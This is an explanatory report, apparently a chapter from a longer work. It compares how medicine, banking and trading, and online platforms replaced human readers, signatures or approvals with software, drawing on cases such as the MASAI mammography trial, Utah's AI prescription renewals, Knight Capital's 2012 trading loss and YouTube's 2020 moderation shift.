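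## How does medicine let a machine replace a reader or a signature?

Medicine usually has better evidence than the armed forces about how far to trust a machine. If a screening programme misses a cancer, a doctor will often diagnose it later, and researchers can then count the miss. They have therefore been able to test AI in place of a particular person, such as the second radiologist to read a mammogram.

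### Why two people read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). Usually, the two work independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle doubtful cases (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, and most show no cancer.

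The second reader finds many cancers that the first misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* compared 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark with the diagnoses women received over the next two years. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers, while two readers with arbitration caught 73.9%, without more false alarms.

But cancer is rare among screened women. If about seven in 1,000 have it, a gain of ten percentage points means finding one extra cancer for roughly every 1,400 second readings. Many countries are short of radiologists, so it would help to know in advance which scans most need a second reader.

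### An AI score decides how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used software to determine how many radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

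About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The average scan therefore had about 1.1 readings instead of two, or 45% fewer, which accounts for the 44% fall in reading workload that the trial measured.

The software took over only the decision about whether a scan needed a second opinion. A radiologist still read every scan, and people still decided whom to call back for tests.

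*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear scan and the next screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
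| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed by a small margin. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Gommers and colleagues noted that the trial was too small to show superiority on this measure.

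The rise in detection is statistically solid, but its value is harder to judge. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more optimistic view because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women avoided serious illness.

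Sorting the scans also changes how hard each reader's job is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested MASAI's version of the software on Norwegian mammograms, and found that 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, about one scan in 18 in the high-risk group contained a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about one in 1,100 in the low-risk group. Rare errors are harder for reviewers to catch, as the signal detection example showed, so sorting probably makes cancers easier to catch in the high-risk group and harder to catch in the low-risk group, where only one radiologist reads each scan. MASAI measured only the combined effect of the sorting, the marks on the images and the loss of the second reader.

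### What screening programmes have done since

In November 2021, before results from MASAI were available, Copenhagen's screening programme began having one senior radiologist read scans that an AI system rated as probably normal, while two radiologists still read the rest. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had a third fewer scans to read. These figures compare the periods before and after the switch, so other changes may have contributed.

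Germany's PRAIM study was larger, with 463,094 women, but it kept both readers. Radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination. The software marked some scans as normal and warned radiologists who were about to pass a suspicious scan. They detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women when using AI. PRAIM is good evidence that AI can help radiologists in ordinary practice, but it didn't test the effect of removing one of the two readers.

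In Stockholm, the ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI as an independent reader. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI as the only initial reader found 2% fewer, which also counted as non-inferior. In both cases, people discussed the suspicious scans before calling a woman back. Capio S:t Göran, the hospital that ran the study, has since replaced one of the two readers with AI.

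In February 2025 the British government announced its own trial, EDITH, which is due to include almost 700,000 women and test whether one specialist with AI can do the work of two. Running a new trial is cautious but defensible, because the existing studies gave AI different amounts of authority. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated an average effect from MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader, but advised against using that average because the three studies addressed different questions.

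### Systems that work without a clinician

In some narrow tasks, no clinician sees the case unless the machine refers it. The best-documented example is IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in April 2018 to check people with diabetes for retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

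*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading centre judged more detailed images of the same eyes. The software recognized 87.2% of people with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had agreed with the FDA beforehand.

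The software would still have told about one in eight people with the disease to come back in a year. But the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, so for them the alternative to the software was often no examination.

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that writes the report for a chest X-ray when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested software for this purpose on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It identified 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, or 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports.

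The software achieved this by passing very few X-rays as normal. It would have reported only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays by itself, plus the ten abnormal ones it missed, so radiologists would still have had to read more than nine in ten X-rays. Even at 99.1%, about one in 13 of the X-rays that the software would have passed as normal was abnormal. Most of these misses were minor, and only one was among the 617 X-rays with critical findings.

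For decades, medical laboratories have used much simpler software to release results without human review. In autoverification, a program applies fixed rules to each blood test. It checks that the instrument reported no fault, that recent control samples gave the right values, and that the result is within set limits and close enough to the patient's previous one. Results that pass go straight to the doctor who ordered the test, and a laboratory technologist examines the rest. For example, a technologist reviews a potassium result high enough to endanger the heart, because damaged blood cells in the sample can produce the same number.

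These rules are easy to inspect and test, but they flag only results that look unusual. If someone swaps the tubes of two patients with similar values, both results may pass. The College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to have a way to suspend autoverification quickly when something goes wrong.

| Task | What the software may decide | What it must refer |
|---|---|---|
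| Breast screening in MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read a scan | Every diagnosis |
| Diabetic eye screening | Whether a patient needs a specialist now or another test in a year | Suspected disease and unusable photographs |
| Chest X-rays | That an X-ray is normal | Any X-ray it isn't confident about |
| Laboratory results | That a result can go out unseen | Results outside the limits, sudden changes and instrument faults |

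### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, the authority at issue is a doctor's signature. Since January 2026, residents have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through Doctronic, an AI service that covers about 190 medicines (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). State law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily relax a rule for one company to gather evidence.

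The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It may then renew the prescription for up to 90 days. It must send a case to a doctor if the patient asks for one, the answers conflict or the case is too complex. A pharmacist can also refer a renewal back. The software may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

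The number of renewals that doctors must check first has changed. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, set three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
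- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The 250-prescription requirement originally covered all medicines together, although Fortune (2026) reported in January that it applied to each group separately. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines now leaves the first stage only after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. Under the old rule, doctors could have reviewed mostly blood-pressure pills before the AI began renewing blood thinners on its own. If the groups are the nine classes of medicine on Doctronic's list, the new rule requires 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. Even if a group's 250 renewals contained no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 1.2%.

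In practice, doctors have not always agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors were still checking everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. One or the other approved 97% of the renewals.

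This is probably where Doctronic gets the 97% agreement with doctors that it publicly cites. But a second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. When the AI declined to renew, doctors considered it overly cautious 31% of the time, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the AI will approve more borderline cases, and its earlier agreement rate will be a less reliable guide to its performance.

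The pilot has also grown slowly. It received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. If only those completed requests count towards the 250 per group, at most two groups could have finished the first stage in nine months. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Doctronic reports no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are checking its figures for the state. The agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the state extended it, but in mid-November Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

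### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

Utah holds both a doctor and the company running the AI responsible for its prescriptions. A licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, the company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue.

The doctor bears less responsibility than this suggests. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not take action against a doctor who did nothing more than serve as the named prescriber for a renewal and rely on the AI. The signature therefore no longer shows that a doctor judged the case, and a mistake need not put the doctor's licence at risk. An air traffic controller also loses responsibility during a TCAS manoeuvre, but the aviation rule clearly requires the crew to follow the system.

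Doctronic's terms of service may also limit a patient who sues. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found that the terms capped damages and required individual arbitration. Utah says it prohibits companies from broadly disclaiming liability, and its slides list changes to the terms to clarify who is liable. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled such questions, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to rule.

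### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it was running, and argued that it was the body best placed to judge whether a renewal met the standard of care. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This was a good answer about the risk to patients at the time, but the board was also concerned about what would happen once those reviews stopped.

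Doctors also object that a renewal is a chance to notice that something has changed. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' histories or situations have often changed after six months. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests, and the JAMA Internal Medicine researchers found no public evidence that the software could see the results. It asks patients whether they have had the tests. A patient who misremembers could therefore get a renewal that a doctor looking at the chart would have refused. The rules for referring difficult cases would not catch the mistake, because nothing in the conversation would look wrong.

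Doctronic replies that doctors often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. For these reasons, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls the pilot a measured step.

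The service should be compared with ordinary practice, but the pilot was not designed to do that. It mainly measures how often doctors agree with the AI, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, and how fast and popular the service is. A randomized trial could compare missed doses, hospital visits and overdue blood tests between patients who use the service and patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way. About three months after the launch, the state reported no serious safety incidents but said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

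Utah has set stricter terms in its later agreements. Doctronic's original agreement listed what to measure but set no pass mark. Legion Health's system, which renews psychiatric medicines, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In pilots where AI also diagnoses a condition and starts treatment, such as one for mild acne, two doctors must approve every prescription at first. If a severe adverse event occurs after that, the system returns to full human review. In October the state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

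### Why medicine hands over one task at a time

Regulators in the United States and Europe authorize medical software for a stated purpose, so a company must define the task before it can sell the product. A narrow task is also easier to test, because researchers can agree in advance on what counts as a mistake. Researchers in the MASAI trial, for example, could check for harm partway through. Among 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not yet statistically significant, but there was no sign that detection had fallen (*Augmentation or erosion?* covers the trial's successive analyses).

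Medicine also already had specialists who could take difficult cases from a machine. Software that can refer a case doesn't have to be right about everything, but someone must have time for the referrals. When Google tried an eye-screening system in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because of the lighting (Beede et al., 2020). In the American trial of IDx-DR, only about 4% of patients had no usable result. A referral rule that works well in one place can therefore overwhelm the specialists in another.

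MASAI has similar limits. It took place in southern Sweden, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced readers might lose more by removing the second reader, especially since the mammogram experiment described earlier found that wrong AI suggestions mislead inexperienced radiologists most. A colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may also lose skill when they rely on AI.

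A more general problem is that software can be updated before a trial reports its results. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 but published its final results in January 2026, because interval cancers take time to appear. By then a newer version of the software was available. On the Norwegian mammograms, the update raised the share of screen-detected cancers given a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, that would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees, from 12.9% to 6.5%. But the share of interval cancers with a score of 10 stayed at about 45%, so the update did little to flag the cancers that radiologists had missed.

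This update seems to have been an improvement, but programmes can't repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every new version. They can run each version on stored scans with known outcomes before using it, as the Norwegian researchers did, and then keep tracking interval cancers. The FDA also lets manufacturers describe certain future changes and how they will test them when they first apply for authorization. Manufacturers then don't have to submit a new application for each of these updates, but they can include only changes they foresaw.

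Small steps can also add up to a large transfer of authority that nobody tested as a whole. Mello warns that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone intended. Doctronic's founders have said they hope to move from renewals to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. A good record with renewals would be weak evidence for that step, because in a renewal a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the medicine.

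## How did banks and trading firms replace human approval?

Lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repay, so banks have long had the records to predict defaults statistically, though those records cover only the applicants the banks accepted (the selective-labels problem). Trading firms had less choice about automating, because computers began sending orders faster than anyone could approve them.

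### From loan officers to cutoffs

A credit score uses an applicant's history, such as late payments and existing debts, to estimate how likely that person is to default. An automated underwriting system combines the score with details of the loan and applies the lender's rules. It typically approves the clear cases and refers the others to a human underwriter. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2018) reports that predictions of this kind largely replaced human assessment of risk in American mortgage lending during the 1990s.

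Suppose a loan earns the bank $500 if the borrower repays and costs it $5,000 if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default is *p*, lending pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 500 > *p* × 5,000,

which is true when *p* is below about 9.1%. The same numbers show why banks kept people for the doubtful cases. Among applicants with a 1% risk, a reviewer who could tell exactly who would default would save the bank $50 per application. For applicants right at the cutoff, the same reviewer would be worth about $455. No real reviewer is that good, but the most that a reviewer could add is highest at the cutoff.

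The people who choose the cutoff decide thousands of cases at once, and a shared system applies their choice at many lenders. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024) estimate in *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* that Loan Prospector, the underwriting system of the mortgage buyer Freddie Mac, increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 18% where lenders adopted it. They calculate that the standards in this and similar systems could explain more than half of the growth in US house prices between 1993 and 2002, though Foote and colleagues did not find large effects on prices. Even if the effect on prices was small, a mistaken rule in a shared system affects the customers of every lender that uses it, rather than only those of one loan officer's office.

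### Where human judgement still helps

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomized experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky, complex ones. This weakens the case for automating the easy loans and sending the hard ones to people, unless those people know something the system doesn't.

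*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested how much staff knowledge adds to automated credit recommendations. It studied 428 suppliers that act as lenders by letting business customers pay later. The suppliers had more than 7,000 borrowers each on average, and a neural network scored every borrower and recommended a credit line. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended line. The instructions told staff to use it for their "expertise and private information".

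Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media. It made payment performance worse where many suppliers competed for the same borrower. Total orders grew much faster in the group with the slider, so staff may have been accepting more risk to win business.

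The experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Even before it began, the amounts lent differed from the recommended credit lines by 62% on average. Some suppliers let staff depart from the recommendation only with a senior manager's approval. The slider let staff change the number in the credit report itself, so part of its effect may have come from removing the need for that approval. Two months is also a short time to judge a loan portfolio, and Costello and colleagues did not register their borrower categories in advance.

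At a Chinese small-business lender, people made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Loan officers then took over again, with the AI's recommendations in front of them (*The value of Man in AI and Man*, slide presentation). Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the officers added more profit when they used information that was hard to put into figures, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. How lenders instruct their officers may matter too. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

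Discretion also lets loan officers act on prejudice, although this seems to have only a small effect on American mortgage approvals. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that applicants' recorded risk explains most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. Risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of the remaining gap of one to two percentage points. Automated systems that did not consider race also approved minority applicants less often, because these applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Removing human discretion would therefore leave most of the racial gap.

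### What approval layers do to information

Economists use the term "soft information" for what a loan officer knows but finds hard to prove to anyone else, such as whether a client's managers are competent. An officer who needs a superior's approval has less reason to collect it, because an impression of someone's character is much harder to convey than a profit figure.

Liberti (2003), in *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information*, studied a bank in Argentina that promoted some of its corporate account officers to "senior bankers" in September 2000. They no longer reported to a unit head, but their pay scheme stayed the same. When senior bankers set the price of short-term business loans, ratings of soft qualities such as a client's management had roughly three times as much influence as financial figures. Among officers who still reported to a unit head, the financial figures mattered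 more. Clients also said that the senior bankers gave them more time. The study covers only about 25 officers, and the bank chose whom to promote, so the bankers' own abilities may explain some of the difference.

*How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019), a much larger study of the opposite change, found matching results. Under a fixed rule, a large Indian bank added a layer of management to any branch that did enough business for eight quarters in a row. Among loans small enough for the lowest layer to approve, new lending then fell by 9.9%, delinquencies rose by 30% and returns fell by 15%. The harm was much smaller in states where bribery was common, presumably because a supervisor there also prevented corrupt loans. An approval layer can thus be worth keeping for its effect on the people below it, even if it seldom overturns a decision.

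These two banks changed their hierarchies without a new source of information. *Information, Credit, and Organization* (Liberti, Seru and Vig, 2021) describes a bank that changed its hierarchy after gaining one. In 1998 a credit registry in Argentina, through which banks share borrowers' records, expanded to cover many more of them. One multinational bank then moved decisions about the newly covered borrowers from division managers down to loan officers. Each division had about five loan officers and lost one or two, while those who stayed handled more borrowers. Profits on the affected borrowers rose by about 2.4%. The bank did not move decisions about borrowers the registry had always covered, so a general drive to cut costs is an unlikely explanation. This is some of the best evidence that better information can itself cause an organization to remove an approval.

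Credit scores had a similar effect in a randomized trial at a bank that lends to small businesses. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* reports that scores reduced managers' involvement in approving loans and made lending more profitable. Members of the credit committee also worked harder even before a score was available, if they expected one. In Athey and colleagues' model, by contrast, people try less when a machine may supply the answer. The committee may have worked harder because a score would soon show whether it had read an application carelessly.

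### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A bad loan takes months to go wrong, but a trading program can lose more than a firm can afford before anyone finds the cause. This happened on 1 August 2012 to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

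Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

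The setting therefore still started Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop after the change.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on the warning before the market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

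Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, which it would have passed within the first second if the positions grew at a steady rate. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. While SMARS kept trading, staff searched for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the people who were formally on the loop spent the crucial minutes trying to repair it.

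The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. A $100 check would have been worth making even with a one in 4.6 million chance of catching an error this expensive. Knight had never required a check for SMARS, although other groups at the firm had written procedures for installing code, so it did not drop the check out of trust in the system.

### Setting limits instead of approving trades

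The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they get there:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds
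- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must also review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

An automatic limit caps the damage however slowly people react. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. Had a limit stopped it at $200 million in positions, a 7% loss would have been about $14 million. People decide how large the limits are, who may raise them and what to do when the system reaches one, but nobody approves individual trades. They make fewer decisions and have time to think about each, but a mistake in one affects every order that follows.

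Limits also stop only errors that somebody anticipated. Knight had a control that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders. In October 2011, another Knight system had used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

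The executive's signature added little. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive had not noticed the difference, and a report with certifications from eight senior employees contained a similar mistake. A more serious problem was that the reviews behind the certification had mostly listed existing controls, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. A certificate can make an executive answerable for a system's limits, but an executive who relies on such reviews has no more real authority than a clerk who signs every payment without reading it. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million (SEC), a small sum compared with the trading loss.

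Payment companies have since proposed a similar arrangement for AI agents that shop. In April 2025 Visa announced a programme in which an agent can pay by card within spending limits and conditions that the cardholder sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published that September, lets a user either approve a finished shopping basket or sign instructions in advance, including a maximum price, and leave the purchase to the agent. With instructions signed in advance, the agent could still buy the wrong item within the maximum price.

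### Who checks the model?

Banks that let models make decisions also need people to check the models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on how to do this. It called for independent validation by people who neither built the model nor depend on it. They were to examine its assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it while it was in use.

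The guidance also asked for "effective challenge", by which the regulators meant criticism from people who know enough to find a model's weaknesses, have a reason to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Human checks elsewhere have lacked the last condition most often. Even an expert validator does not provide effective challenge if the lending department can ignore the validator's objections.

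On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this framework. Their new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), ties the amount of scrutiny to the risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents it withdrew, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and still covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic.

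The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", a phrase quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A large bank therefore has specific guidance for a conventional scoring model, but not for an agent that reads the same applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to agents, and that the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents. It may be sensible for regulators to wait while the technology changes so quickly, but for now each bank must work out for itself what counts as adequate validation of an agent.

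### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

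The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it, because it only calculated scores and the banks decided whom to lend to. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case that began with a refused loan. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract (National Law Review). Although the banks had formal authority over loans, the judges relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

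Otherwise, applicants could have lost their right to an explanation. Under the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The bank often can't provide this because the agency calculated the score, and the agency could have replied that it hadn't made any decision.

The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it (Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*). They left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

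The ruling gives lenders a reason to let staff override scores more often, but it doesn't set a percentage of overrides above which the score no longer counts as the decision. Overrides made only to show independence would probably make lending worse, as the studies of hiring and bail suggest. A lender would do better to give its staff discretion over the borrowers they know something about, as the suppliers with the slider did.

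## What happened when online platforms cut human review?

Lenders often send applications near a cutoff to people, and online platforms do something similar with posts. A classifier, a program that learns from past decisions, scores each post for how likely it is to break the rules. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores, and sends the rest to human moderators. Authors can appeal removals, and users can report posts that the classifier passed.

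### Where to set the threshold

Suppose users publish a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break the rules, and the classifier scores them as follows:

| Score | Posts that break the rules | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 3,920 | 80 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,600 | 400 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 2,600 | 1,400 |
| Below 0.50 | 880 | 988,120 |

The platform removes every post that scores 0.95 or more, and moderators read the 7,000 posts that score between 0.50 and 0.95. The first row below shows the daily results if moderators judge 90% of these correctly. The other rows show the results without moderators, when the platform can adjust only a single threshold.

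| Arrangement | Harmless posts removed | Harmful posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators judge the middle | 260 | 1,400 |
| No moderators, remove at 0.95 | 80 | 6,080 |
| No moderators, remove at 0.80 | 480 | 3,480 |
| No moderators, remove at 0.50 | 1,880 | 880 |

Without moderators, the platform must accept about four times as much missed harm, about seven times as many wrongful removals, or some of both.

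The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If a post with score *s* really has that chance of breaking the rules, a missed violation costs *H* and a wrongful removal costs *W*, then removing the post is better when

*s* × *H* > (1 − *s*) × *W*.

A platform without moderators should remove posts that score above *W*/(*W* + *H*), where *W* is the harm of wrongly removing a post and *H* is the harm of wrongly leaving one up. This threshold is 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.95 if a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad. Most people would choose a much lower threshold for material that endangers children than for insults.

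Automatic removal can also change what people post later. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analysed 412 million Facebook comments, comparing those just above a moderation threshold with otherwise very similar ones just below it. People whose comments the software deleted commented less and broke the rules less often afterwards, and the drop in rule-breaking lasted longer. Hiding comments instead of deleting them had little effect.

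### Spring 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their moderators home and relied more on software. They did this because of the pandemic, not because they had come to trust the software. YouTube expected its systems to make more mistakes than its reviewers, so the episode is useful evidence of what the reviewers had been contributing.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the same choice as the table above. The company could remove only the videos its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or it could let software remove more, which would also take down some harmless ones. It chose to let software remove more. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

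The figures for the quarter before the pandemic come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). Those for early 2020 come from Tubefilter (2020) and The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The last row is from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of appeals |
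|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| A later quarter, published by early 2025 | 9.1 million | 369,000 | 46,000 | 13% |

Google has since revised the reinstatements for late 2019, so the first row is approximate (Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*).

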